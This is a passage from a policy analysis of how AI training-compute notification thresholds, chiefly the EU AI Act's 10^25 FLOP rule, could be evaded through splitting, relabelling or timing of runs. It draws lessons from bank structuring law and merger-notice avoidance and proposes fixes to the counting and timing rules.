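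A one-day window would be too short for training, because the hypothetical run takes 35 days. A one-year window would cover most pauses between stages, but it would also catch customers who aren't training anything. A firm that rents 10,000 chips to run finished models all year performs far more than 10^25 operations, and the cloud company would have to report it unless it could distinguish this use from training. US banks accept this kind of over-reporting and file roughly 20 million cash reports a year, most of them about lawful business. An AI regulator with a few dozen staff could not use anywhere near that many reports.

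### Structuring as an offence

The aggregation rule leaves an obvious gap. A customer can deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, or use two banks that don't know about each other's deposits. American law therefore makes structuring a separate offence. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids anyone to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. The offence can extend over several banks and several days, and the money need not come from a crime.

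*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) shows that the wording of a rule against splitting can determine whether a conviction stands. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and brought $100,000 in cash to pay part of it. When the casino told him it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000, he went from bank to bank and bought cashier's cheques for slightly less than that amount at each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished only "willful" violations, and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew it was illegal to split the cash this way, not merely that he was trying to prevent a report.

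Congress removed that requirement for structuring later the same year. Prosecutors must still prove that a customer knew about the bank's duty to report and arranged the transactions to avoid it, but they no longer have to prove that the customer knew structuring was a crime.

A law on AI training could prohibit a developer from splitting a run, or having others perform parts of it, to avoid giving notice. It should state, as Congress eventually did, that a developer can violate the prohibition without knowing about it. Proof of purpose would probably be easier to find than in Ratzlaf's case, because large training runs require budgets, schedules and many engineers. A plan that treats three "independent" runs as stages of one model would be strong evidence.

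Such an offence would place little burden on developers with ordinary reasons for training in stages, as long as the law protected them from having to justify every pause. The law should also exempt a developer that makes its model smaller to stay below the threshold. The offence would not help with chains of unrelated firms, because Company B may not know that its modification takes the total past 10^25, in which case it could not be shown to have acted for the purpose of avoiding the threshold.

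### Merger deals arranged to avoid a notice

Merger law has the same problem with much larger sums. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US antitrust agencies of deals above certain values and wait, usually for up to 30 days, before completing them. *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the agencies to disregard any transaction or device meant to avoid this duty and apply the law to "the substance of the transaction".

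In 2016 Toshiba needed money quickly and sold its medical equipment business to Canon for about $6 billion. A newly created company temporarily held the voting shares, which let Canon pay before the antitrust review. The Federal Trade Commission rejected the argument that a legitimate reason for the sale as a whole justified the structure. It treats a structure as an avoidance device if the benefit that motivated it came from avoiding or delaying the notice. The two companies paid penalties of $2.5 million each in 2019, which was little compared with the benefit of completing the deal on time.

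HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes a more recent example, Nvidia's deal with the AI chip designer Groq. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key employees, instead of buying its shares or assets. The companies apparently did not file a notice. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested in a letter to Nvidia that the deal's structure might be an avoidance device. An advantage of the rule is that this question can arise even if legislators didn't foresee this kind of deal. But the senators could raise it only after the deal had become public.

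For training, a rule of this kind would let an authority ignore how a developer had divided a run and count the model's total. The FTC's test would work well here. A developer that uses two sites because neither has enough electricity gets a benefit unrelated to the notice. But if a developer transfers its model to a sister company for the last quarter of training, then takes it back, and can name no advantage except avoiding the notice, the authority should add the parts together. The burden would fall mainly on companies with complicated structures, which would need legal advice before a run and could not always be sure how the rule applied.

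The European Union's merger rules add some staged deals together regardless of why the buyer split them. Under Article 5(2) of the 2004 Merger Regulation, two or more purchases of parts of a business within two years between the same parties count as one, dated to the last purchase. A buyer that acquires a business in four pieces over 18 months therefore has to add the pieces together.

An equivalent for AI would add up all training by one group on the same model, and on anything derived from it, within two years. Officials could apply it without reading anyone's emails. It would burden developers who update an old model every few months, because their small additions would eventually pass the threshold. The AI Act's lifecycle rule is stricter because it has no time limit, so developers can't avoid it by waiting. But few developers would leave a half-trained model unused for two years while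 competitors released better ones, so the time limit would make little difference in practice.

The most useful thing AI law could borrow from merger law is its treatment of groups. American and European merger rules generally count a company together with the businesses it controls and those that control it. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue towards a developer's $500 million threshold, but its wording on computation refers only to the developer. Lawmakers would have to define control carefully. Asil, Barrios and Wollmann argue in *Misaligned Measures of Control* (2023) that a poor definition gives private equity firms a loophole in American merger law. A definition based only on majority ownership could likewise miss the link between an AI company and a minority investor it depends on for chips.

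### When the United States raised its merger threshold

In 2001 Congress raised the minimum size for a merger notice to $50 million, from between $10 million and $15 million. Wollmann (2019) used this change in *Stealth Consolidation* to study what companies do when they no longer have to report mergers.

Using data from 1994 to 2011, he compared deals of a size that the new threshold exempted from notification with larger deals that always required it. Within each group, he also compared mergers between competitors, which the authorities are most likely to oppose, with other mergers. An economic boom should increase the number of mergers in all four categories, whereas the new threshold should mainly affect newly exempt mergers between competitors.

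Wollmann found that notifications fell by 70% and investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors then rose sharply among the exempt deals, by an estimated 324 a year, while the larger deals showed no such divergence. In the *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018), he repeated the analysis without deals above $150 million and without the software industry, and the results barely changed. The design is convincing because it makes it hard to attribute the rise to the economy or to one unusual sector.

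These companies were making deals they would probably not have attempted if they had expected a review, rather than splitting larger ones. A threshold can therefore change what people do below it as well as how they report it. The effect would probably be weaker for AI training, because a European notice doesn't lead to a decision on whether the run may continue, whereas a merger notice can lead to a lawsuit to stop the deal. The merger evidence would be a closer guide to the effects of a rule that required approval for training runs.

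Critics, including Stapp (2019) in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, questioned whether the additional mergers did any harm. The objection was fair, because Wollmann had counted mergers but not measured prices or quality. Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis clinics answers it for one industry. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, exempt mergers reduced the quality of care. If companies had reported all dialysis mergers between 1996 and 2017, the benefits would have been worth about $2 billion, at a cost of $10 million. Nobody has a comparable estimate for training runs just below 10^25 FLOP, so lawmakers can't use this result to decide where to set an AI threshold, but it does show that reporting smaller cases can cost little compared with the harm it prevents.

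It is less clear whether companies also adjusted deal prices to stay below the threshold. Wollmann counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but also 200 at $45 million and 142 at $55 million, because negotiators like round numbers. He thought manipulation unlikely, since the law forbids it. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found more deals than expected just below the threshold (*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). If they are right, the rule against avoidance did not stop companies from choosing a price below the threshold, perhaps because a price is easy to defend as the result of negotiation. An AI developer has similar freedom when it estimates the size of a future run.

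Companies below the merger threshold also became more secretive. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann examined about 123,000 deals, 60% of which had no published price. After 2001, the number of deals without a published price rose by nearly 50% relative to the others. A company that has to notify the authorities gains little by hiding the price from the public, because the authorities already know it. An exempt company, however, might attract their attention by publishing it. AI developers just below a compute threshold have the same reason not to publish their parameter and training token counts, which outsiders need to check whether a run was below the threshold.

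## Can training be relabelled so that it does not count?

A developer can't take a training run out of the European count by calling it something else, because the Commission counts all computation that changes a model's parameters. The work around the run is easier to relabel, because the Commission excludes some of it. This work includes generating training data, training a larger model to teach a smaller one, and experimenting. The hypothetical developer with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP needs to move only slightly more than a sixth of its total into the excluded categories to avoid giving notice.

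### What counts besides the run itself

EU legislators included synthetic data generation, along with pre-training and fine-tuning, in cumulative training compute. They did so in a recital of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles. Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates and a developer then uses for training. The European Commission drew on this recital for its general rule that providers should count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It also gave examples of computation that providers may leave out and warned that this list may change with the technology.

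If synthetic data is not public, the provider must count the operations that generated it, including those for samples it threw away. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the operations for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten.

Counting the discarded samples makes a large difference. A model uses about two operations per parameter to generate a token, and training on a token takes about six. If the samples are equally long and the same model generates them and learns from them, generating 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on the best ten takes 60, for a total of 260. Counting only the ten kept samples would give 20 for generation and 60 for training, for a total of 80.

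The same applies to the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, gives an extreme example. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

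### Public data, tests and failed experiments

The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since that data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This reason is good when a developer collects billions of web pages and can't tell which ones another company's chatbot wrote, but it doesn't apply to data the developer generated itself.

Suppose the hypothetical developer used 3 × 10^24 of its 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate training text. If it publishes the text, its count falls to 9 × 10^24. Publishing gives competitors data that cost roughly $3 million to $6 million to produce, but the developer may accept that to avoid the notice. The guidelines don't specify how easy the data must be to find or when the developer must publish it. The Commission could close this gap by limiting the exclusion to data that other people generated.

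The computation used to make purchased data is harder to count, because the buyer may not know how much there was. The rule on private data still makes no exception for data a provider buys. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a dataset built with 17 models, many of them closed models whose makers had not disclosed their computation. A supplier could state the figure in the sales contract, just as a company that publishes a model could state its training compute.

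The European Commission also excludes "purely diagnostic" work, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This work does not improve the model, and if it counted, a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to test less. But a developer could record data generation as testing. If a model attempts a million programming problems and the developer later trains on the correct solutions, the test has become part of training. An authority therefore has to check how the developer used the outputs, whatever the developer called the work at the time.

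Research offers more room for relabelling. The Commission excludes computation that improves a model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. Such lessons would be hard to assign to one model because they help with every later one. But this category is very large. If final runs made up 9.6% of the hypothetical developer's research and development compute spending, as at OpenAI in 2024, moving a quarter of its run into the research budget would increase that budget by less than 3%, which an auditor looking at totals would hardly notice.

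The exclusion for failed experiments also conflicts with the rule on discarded samples. A developer could generate ten batches of ten samples, train on the best batch and call the other nine failed experiments. It would then count ten samples, although it needed all 100 to find the best batch. A clearer rule would count an entire data project if any of its output goes into the model.

A smaller exclusion covers the recomputation of activations, which are intermediate results that software can delete to save memory and calculate again later. Recomputation repeats earlier work and doesn't train the model any further. Recalculating all activations adds about two operations per parameter to the usual six, so a developer that counts every operation its chips performed can deduct up to a quarter. The hypothetical developer could falsely claim this deduction and report 9 × 10^24 operations instead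 of 1.2 × 10^25. An official could expose the false claim with the parameter formula, which never includes recomputation.

### A student below the threshold with a teacher above it

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. The student acquires much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then trains a student with 6 × 10^24. The Commission does not count the teacher's training towards the student, so the student is below the threshold, although training the two models took 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

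The company does have to count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs for the student, because those outputs are private synthetic data. A teacher with 500 billion parameters uses about 10^12 FLOP per token, so generating two trillion tokens adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the student's total to 8 × 10^24, still below the threshold. The total would reach 10^25 only if the teacher generated four trillion tokens.

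The exclusion helps the company only if the student starts with new parameters. If the company makes the student by removing parts of the teacher, it has to count the teacher's training too, because the Commission counts the computation behind any parameters that a provider reuses.

The Commission doesn't explain this exclusion, but there are practical reasons for it. One teacher can have dozens of students, and if each had to count the teacher's 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a model small enough to run on a phone would be treated like a frontier model. The teacher may also belong to another company that keeps its figures secret. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably work out how much of a teacher's training goes into improving its student.

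Even so, the exclusion rewards companies that put most of their computation into a teacher they never release. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher an "incognito" model. A company that sold the teacher in the EU would have to notify the Commission of it, but if the company keeps it in-house, on the narrow reading of the AI Act it doesn't have to give notice of either the teacher or the student. *GPAI Consultation*, a response to the Commission from the German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe, also warned that developers can use distillation to improve a model considerably without attributing the computation to it.

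The Commission could challenge this arrangement under its rule on internal models that are essential for providing a product. A teacher model is arguably essential to the student model that the company sells, so the company would have to give notice of the teacher.

It treats whatever a provider develops from a large pre-training run as the same model, so it could also argue that the student is a later stage of the teacher. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) similarly says, of the lower threshold for general-purpose models, that a distilled variant is still general-purpose if the original was. But the later-stage argument is hard to reconcile with the explicit exclusion of a teacher's training. The argument about essential processes is stronger because it treats the teacher as a separate model and doesn't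 require adding the teacher's computation to the student's.

The Commission also leaves out the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It again gives no reason, but the attribution problem is similar. The exclusion covers only their training, so under the general rule a developer should still count the computation used to run them.

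Extra training can improve a model while using very little compute. Erben and colleagues examined a related technique, which the developers of the open model Tülu 405B used to train it to prefer better answers. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original model, and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. An auxiliary model would need much more compute than this to move a developer across the threshold, but the guidelines set no limit on its size.

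### How much computation these techniques save

Pistillo and Villalobos used evidence available in 2024 to estimate how much training compute several techniques save. They proposed adjusting the thresholds accordingly.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Evidence | Proposed correction in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reuse, including distillation | Up to about 10 times | Sizes of teachers and students; training of game-playing agents | A threshold of 10^24 FLOP, or duties for every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold |
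| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | Small models that researchers enlarged, compared with models trained from scratch | A threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
| More computation per request | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request | Earlier estimates, and tests in which models made repeated attempts | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

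The tenfold figure for model reuse is best read as an upper limit. It rests partly on student models seven to ten times smaller than their teachers, but the difference in size doesn't show that they were equally capable. In a direct comparison of language models with the same performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less computation, a 2.5-fold reduction. Reinforcement learning experiments that reused earlier agents needed 10 to 15 times less computation to match those agents, but only two to five times less to surpass them.

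Adjusting the European threshold for a 2.5-fold saving would lower it to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would still cover the student in the example. Covering every student of a large teacher instead would also bring in the phone-sized models. It would be simpler to require notice of the teacher when its training begins, whether or not the company plans to release it. The authority would then know about the largest run and could ask about the teacher's students.

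In model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained model by adding new, untrained parameters. The 76% saving comes from a small image model, and the savings for two small language models in the same study were 39% and 60%. The Commission already counts the original model's training, so the total omits no computation and the saving is a real gain in efficiency. A lower threshold for each efficient technique would also give developers a new reason to relabel, because they could avoid the lower threshold for expansion by describing it as ordinary training.

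A developer can also train less and have the finished model use more computation on each request, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. For mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100,000 to a million times more computation per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. Under their proposal, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as 10^26 FLOP if it used 1,000 times the usual computation per request.

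They acknowledge that this is expensive, so developers may rarely do it, and that regulators would have to monitor hundreds of smaller models. The correction also works poorly with prior notification, because customers may decide only after release how much computation to use per request. Erben and colleagues count such use towards the developer's total only if it takes place during training.

Pistillo and Villalobos also caution that researchers did not design the underlying experiments to measure these savings. The estimates support the claim that efficient techniques weaken a threshold, but are too rough to use as legal conversion rates.

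Their proposal to count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute has become more important as post-training has grown. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1% of the compute used for pre-training, which is typical. But they cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, went to post-training. That is about a quarter of the compute used for its pre-training, so it would count under the 15% rule.

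If a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and post-training makes up 20% of the total, the total is 1.125 × 10^25 FLOP. The company would not have to give notice under a rule that left out reinforcement learning, but the Commission counts it. Most developers don't publish how they divide their computation, so outsiders can't tell how typical DeepSeek's share was or how much such shares have grown since.

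### What the 30% margin allows

Even a developer that counts the right activities can stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold by estimating low. The European Commission lets providers choose how to estimate and allows a 30% margin, so a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP can stand for a true total of 1.04 × 10^25. The hypothetical developer, whose true total is 1.2 × 10^25, could report 9.3 × 10^24 and stay within the margin. At the limit, a developer could use almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and still report just under 10^25.

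The margin covers only honest uncertainty, so the hypothetical developer can't report 9.3 × 10^24 as its best judgement if its own spreadsheet shows 1.2 × 10^25. Providers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. But a provider whose estimate is below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the Commission won't see the estimate unless it asks.

A stricter rule would require notice whenever the upper end of the range exceeds 10^25, which means any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24. Some developers would report runs that turned out to be below the threshold, but the European notice is short and they could correct it later.

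Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing how they estimate training compute. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of hardware-based and parameter-based estimates and found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both estimates and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). If the parameter method gives 8.5 × 10^24 and the hardware method gives 1.19 × 10^25, a developer that can choose will report the lower figure and avoid giving notice. The geometric mean is about 1.01 × 10^25, so under the recommended rule the developer would have to give notice.

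The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives 9.9 × 10^24 in this example, too low to require a notice. A legislator would have to settle such details. More importantly, an authority with both figures could ask why they differ.

### Research, prototype, narrow model, new version

A developer can also relabel the whole model. The AI Act's exception for research, development and prototyping ends when the developer places the model on the market. Before that, the developer can say its run is only a prototype and it has not decided whether to sell the result. Signed contracts with customers or a launch date in the budget would make this hard to believe. If the developer really keeps the model in-house and labels it "internal use", it is unresolved whether the company counts as a provider.

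The exemption for narrow models has no time limit. Only general-purpose models can fall into the systemic-risk class, so a provider doesn't have to give notice of a model that performs only a narrow range of tasks, even if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's examples of narrow models, trained with 10^24 FLOP, include ones that transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather. The Commission judges a model by what it can competently do, so a developer can't make a general chatbot count as narrow by advertising it only to accountants. It also treats computer code as text, which makes the exemption difficult to claim for a large coding model.

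The rule is weak because the provider alone decides whether its model is narrow. If it thinks a general-purpose model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, it must first notify the Commission and bear the burden of proof. But if it thinks the model isn't general-purpose, it doesn't have to tell anyone. The same procedure would work for both claims. Providers would notify the Commission of any run above 10^25 FLOP and, if they think the model is narrow, argue that in the notice. Few narrow models are likely to be this large, so the extra burden would be small.

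This way, the authority would also learn about specialised models that are dangerous because of what they specialise in. Unlike Executive Order 14110, the AI Act has no separate threshold for biological models, and a biological model that can't produce language or images would probably fall outside its definition of a general-purpose model.

Calling an update a new model doesn't reset the European count. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the draft left open whether a provider's own modifications could create a new model, but the final text rules this out.

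However, this rule gives some companies a reason to use the opposite label. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have extra time to comply, and this extension covers a model's entire lifecycle. A company could therefore present a newly trained model as another version of an old one and delay its notice until August 2027. To test the claim, the Commission would need to find out whether the new parameters came from the old pre-training run, since a shared product name would not prove that they did.

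### A broad rule with exceptions or a closed list

Legislators can define training broadly and list exceptions, as the Commission did, or list only the activities that count. The second approach is easier to follow because developers know what to record. But if the list contained only pre-training and fine-tuning, a developer could leave out any newer technique until legislators amended the list. Nearly all the computation for AlphaGo Zero went into self-play, which such a list might not have included.

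Erben and colleagues recommend an "inclusionary-by-default" approach, which counts computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Despite its name, the approach is narrower than the Commission's general rule in one important respect.

| Activity | Counted by the Commission? | Counted in the external study? |
|---|---|---|
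| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private data that other models could also use | Yes, including discarded samples | No |
| Generating data that depends on the model's current state | Yes, if the data is private | Yes |
| Failed experiments | No | No |
| Earlier training of a distillation teacher | No | No |
| Training an auxiliary model together with the main one | No | Yes, if each depends on the other |

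The study excludes the computation used to generate reusable data because developers can store the data, sell it and use it for many models, much like text written by people. It also describes this computation as hard to measure, since one developer may keep one sample in ten and another one in a hundred. However, it notes that the AI Act's recital names synthetic data generation. The Commission's choice to count this computation is better for preventing evasion, because otherwise a developer could shift computation from training into preparing better data and report only the training.

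The study's rule is better for jointly trained models. If two models improve each other throughout a run, the amount of training that counts shouldn't depend on which one the developer calls auxiliary.

The study also advises against excluding training meant to make a model safer. Such training can improve capabilities too, and a developer could describe much of its reinforcement learning as safety work.

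A broad rule requires more record-keeping, but mostly for developers close to the threshold. A company at 10^24 FLOP can ignore most borderline cases, and one at 5 × 10^25 has to notify however it counts them. To reduce the work further, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out smaller activities that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks about them. This exemption is too generous for runs just above the threshold. If the hypothetical developer leaves out 19% of its 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, its total falls to 9.7 × 10^24 and it gives no notice. A safer rule would excuse developers from keeping detailed records of small activities but require them to include a rough estimate in the total.

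Developers planning a run also need to know which rules will apply to it. Erben and colleagues describe a provider that chooses a technique because it doesn't count, but the definition changes before release. The Commission could avoid this by applying changes to its list only to runs that start afterwards, but developers could then keep using a newly discovered gap in any run already under way.

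## When must notice be given, and can timing defeat it?

A developer can count every operation correctly and still send its notice too late to be useful. The AI Act gives providers up to two weeks to notify, but a company with 100,000 chips can finish the hypothetical run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in three and a half days. The Commission's warning time therefore depends on when the two weeks begin.

### What starts the two weeks

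Under Article 52, the two weeks begin when the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". For a planned run, this is normally known before the model meets the threshold. A recital explains that training takes considerable planning, including an upfront allocation of computing resources, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold.

This is why the European Commission expects an estimate before pre-training. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP must keep updating it for the rest of the model's lifecycle and notify the Commission if it rises above that threshold. When these duties began on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected notices within two weeks, even from companies that were only planning a run above the threshold.

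The guidelines are less clear about how sure a provider has to be. They mention notice when a provider can foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, but the test they set out compares a single estimate with 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a provider's best estimate is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take 30%. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance of passing the threshold is about 41%. The comparison doesn't require notice because the estimate is below 10^25, but the "reasonably likely" test might. Erben and colleagues want the Commission to define "reasonable certainty", which sounds like a higher standard. "Reasonably likely" is better for early warning, because a provider whose model stays below the threshold has only sent a short notice it didn't need to.

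The guidelines also don't specify how far ahead of the run a provider must make the estimate. A provider that does the calculation the evening before the run can argue that its two-week notice period began that evening. The Commission could answer that the Act refers to what the provider knew, and that a signed contract for the chips shows it knew earlier. It could also point out that the Act requires notice "without delay", with two weeks as the outer limit.

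### When the run is shorter than the deadline

At 40% utilisation, the hypothetical developer's 10,000 H100 chips reach the threshold after about 29 days. Doubling the number of chips would halve the time.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to finish 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Computation in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 35 days | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 25,000 | 12 days | 14 days | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
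| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 3.5 days | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

If a company with 100,000 chips makes its estimate the day before the run, it could send the notice more than nine days after the run ends and still meet the two-week limit. Clusters of this size are realistic. Erben and colleagues mention that Meta announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s.

The deadline works better for the largest runs. A run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take 100,000 H100s nearly five months, so notice two weeks after the start would leave the authority more than four months before the run ends. Runs just above the threshold can finish before notice is due if they use large clusters, and faster chips will make this possible for bigger runs. The simplest remedy is to make notice due two weeks after the provider knows that the run will cross the threshold or before pre-training starts, whichever comes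 first.

### Six points at which a developer could notify

Erben and colleagues compare six points in a model's development at which the law could require notice.

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate size, maximum computation available | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, amount of data, rough parameter count | Computation still quite uncertain |
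| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Design and settings tested in smaller runs | Plans may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips | Little time for the authority to prepare |
| Start of training | First day | First measurements of compute use | Resources already committed |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Final total | Too late for prevention |

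Notice is probably best required when a developer commits resources to a training run, because by then it has a reliable estimate of the computation the run will need and has reserved the chips, but has not yet used most of that computation.

Earlier notice gives the authority more time but less information. A developer planning its infrastructure may know that it will have 10,000 chips but not whether it will train for 25 days (8.5 × 10^24 FLOP) or 50 (1.7 × 10^25 FLOP). The authority would also hear about runs that companies later shrink, postpone or cancel. Even late plans can change. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had delayed training. A developer that delays a run after giving notice should have to correct the start date.

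Later notice is more accurate, but at the end of training the authority receives an exact figure for a model that already exists.

The lead times are rough. Erben and colleagues relied on limited public information and informal conversations with company employees, and their figures are inconsistent. In their table, developers commit resources at most two weeks before training. But in their summary they recommend notice when the developer finalises its allocation of compute, "typically 3-4 weeks before training begins", which is when the table places the scaling experiments.

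They more usefully suggest basing the deadline on how long the authority needs to prepare. If it takes four weeks to assign experts and set up tests, the notice should arrive at least four weeks before the model is complete. With 10,000 chips, the hypothetical developer could meet this deadline by notifying on the first day of its 35-day run. With 100,000 chips, it would have to notify about 25 days before the run starts. A deadline counted back from the planned end of training would give the authority the same time to prepare whatever the size of the cluster.

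The first notice can't contain much about risk, because the developer hasn't trained the model yet. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend further submissions when training is complete and when the model is final. They also recommend that the first notice include the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the expected completion date. An official who receives only a FLOP figure can't tell whether the run will last three days or five months.

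### Runs that grow after the first estimate

Suppose the developer plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 chips and doesn't notify. On day 26, shortly before the planned end, the model is still improving, so the managers decide to continue to 1.2 × 10^25. They now know the model will pass the threshold, and they have until day 40 to notify. The run ends on day 35, five days before the deadline.

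The law could prevent this delay at almost no cost to the developer by requiring it to send a notice before extending a run past the threshold. The developer could then continue without waiting for an answer. Waiting would be expensive, since 10,000 idle chips cost between $360,000 and $720,000 a day at the rental prices assumed earlier.

Legislators could add an early-warning threshold at, for example, 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If developers had to notify only when they reached it, the authority would get about two weeks' warning before a model trained on 10,000 chips passed 10^25 FLOP, and a day and a half if the developer used 100,000 chips. The threshold should therefore apply to planned totals as well. This would add notices from developers who never reach 10^25 FLOP, but a company that spends at least $5 million on a run can afford to send a brief notice.

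Reinforcement learning can also take a model over the threshold late in its development. If a developer finishes pre-training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning on 10,000 chips, the second stage takes less than a week, and total compute passes the threshold on the third day. Erben and colleagues explain that large post-training projects can move quickly because the developer reuses the existing architecture and may need fewer scaling experiments. Such projects therefore lack most of the early points in their table.

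A developer should have to update its estimate before it starts any large new stage of training. Its first estimate should include the longest period of reinforcement learning it has planned for. Otherwise it can leave the length undecided until pre-training is over and then say it didn't know.

A developer that postpones part of a model's training until after deployment has some basis for arguing that this part doesn't count, because the Act's recital on cumulative training compute refers to activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". The Commission's lifecycle rule covers later training too, but it appears only in non-binding guidelines. An amendment stating that training counts whenever it takes place would be safer.

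### Training without a clear end

Erben and colleagues expect that some providers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model instead of training it in separate runs. Such a model has no single start date on which to base a deadline.

The cumulative compute of a continuously updated model still rises. If a company uses 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation to update a model without interruption, it adds 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP a day and passes the 10^25 threshold after about 293 days. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice when a provider commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a defined period, but they don't say how long this period should be. If it is a year, this company has to notify at the outset. If it is six months and the company updates its forecast regularly, notice is due around day 110, which still leaves plenty of time before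 the model passes the threshold.

The company could weaken such a rule by approving its budget one quarter at a time and forecasting only the computation it has approved. The law could prevent this by requiring the company to assume in its forecast that training will continue at its current rate, unless it has a firm plan to stop.

A model can keep growing after it passes the threshold. Under Article 52, meeting the threshold triggers the duty to notify, and a model meets it only once, so a notice for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP may be badly out of date two years later. Providers must keep their technical documentation current, but the AI Office sees it only on request. Requiring another notice at each doubling of training compute would keep the authority informed with little paperwork. A model that grew from 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need five notices after the first. If 100,000 H100s trained it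 without interruption, the last notice would come around day 94 of a 146-day run. For fast runs, developers could send the whole schedule in advance and correct it only if it changed.

### Months of use before release

California and New York tie their main reports to a model's release, which can come long after the company starts using it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists the known dates. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Even then, Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to make it generally available.

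These cases don't show that the time before release is growing. Delaney and colleagues believe it has shortened since GPT-4. They cite three weeks of outside testing for GPT-5, though OpenAI may have used that model internally for longer. A short delay can still hide a large difference in ability if models improve quickly.

In *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), Brinton tried to measure that difference at Anthropic between late February and late September 2026. The best internal model was on average about five points ahead of the best public one on a capability index. The figures come from a chart by the evaluation organisation METR, which dates each internal model from when most employees could use it. A small team may have had access earlier, so the real lead could be larger. Outsiders can't easily improve on this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR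 found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

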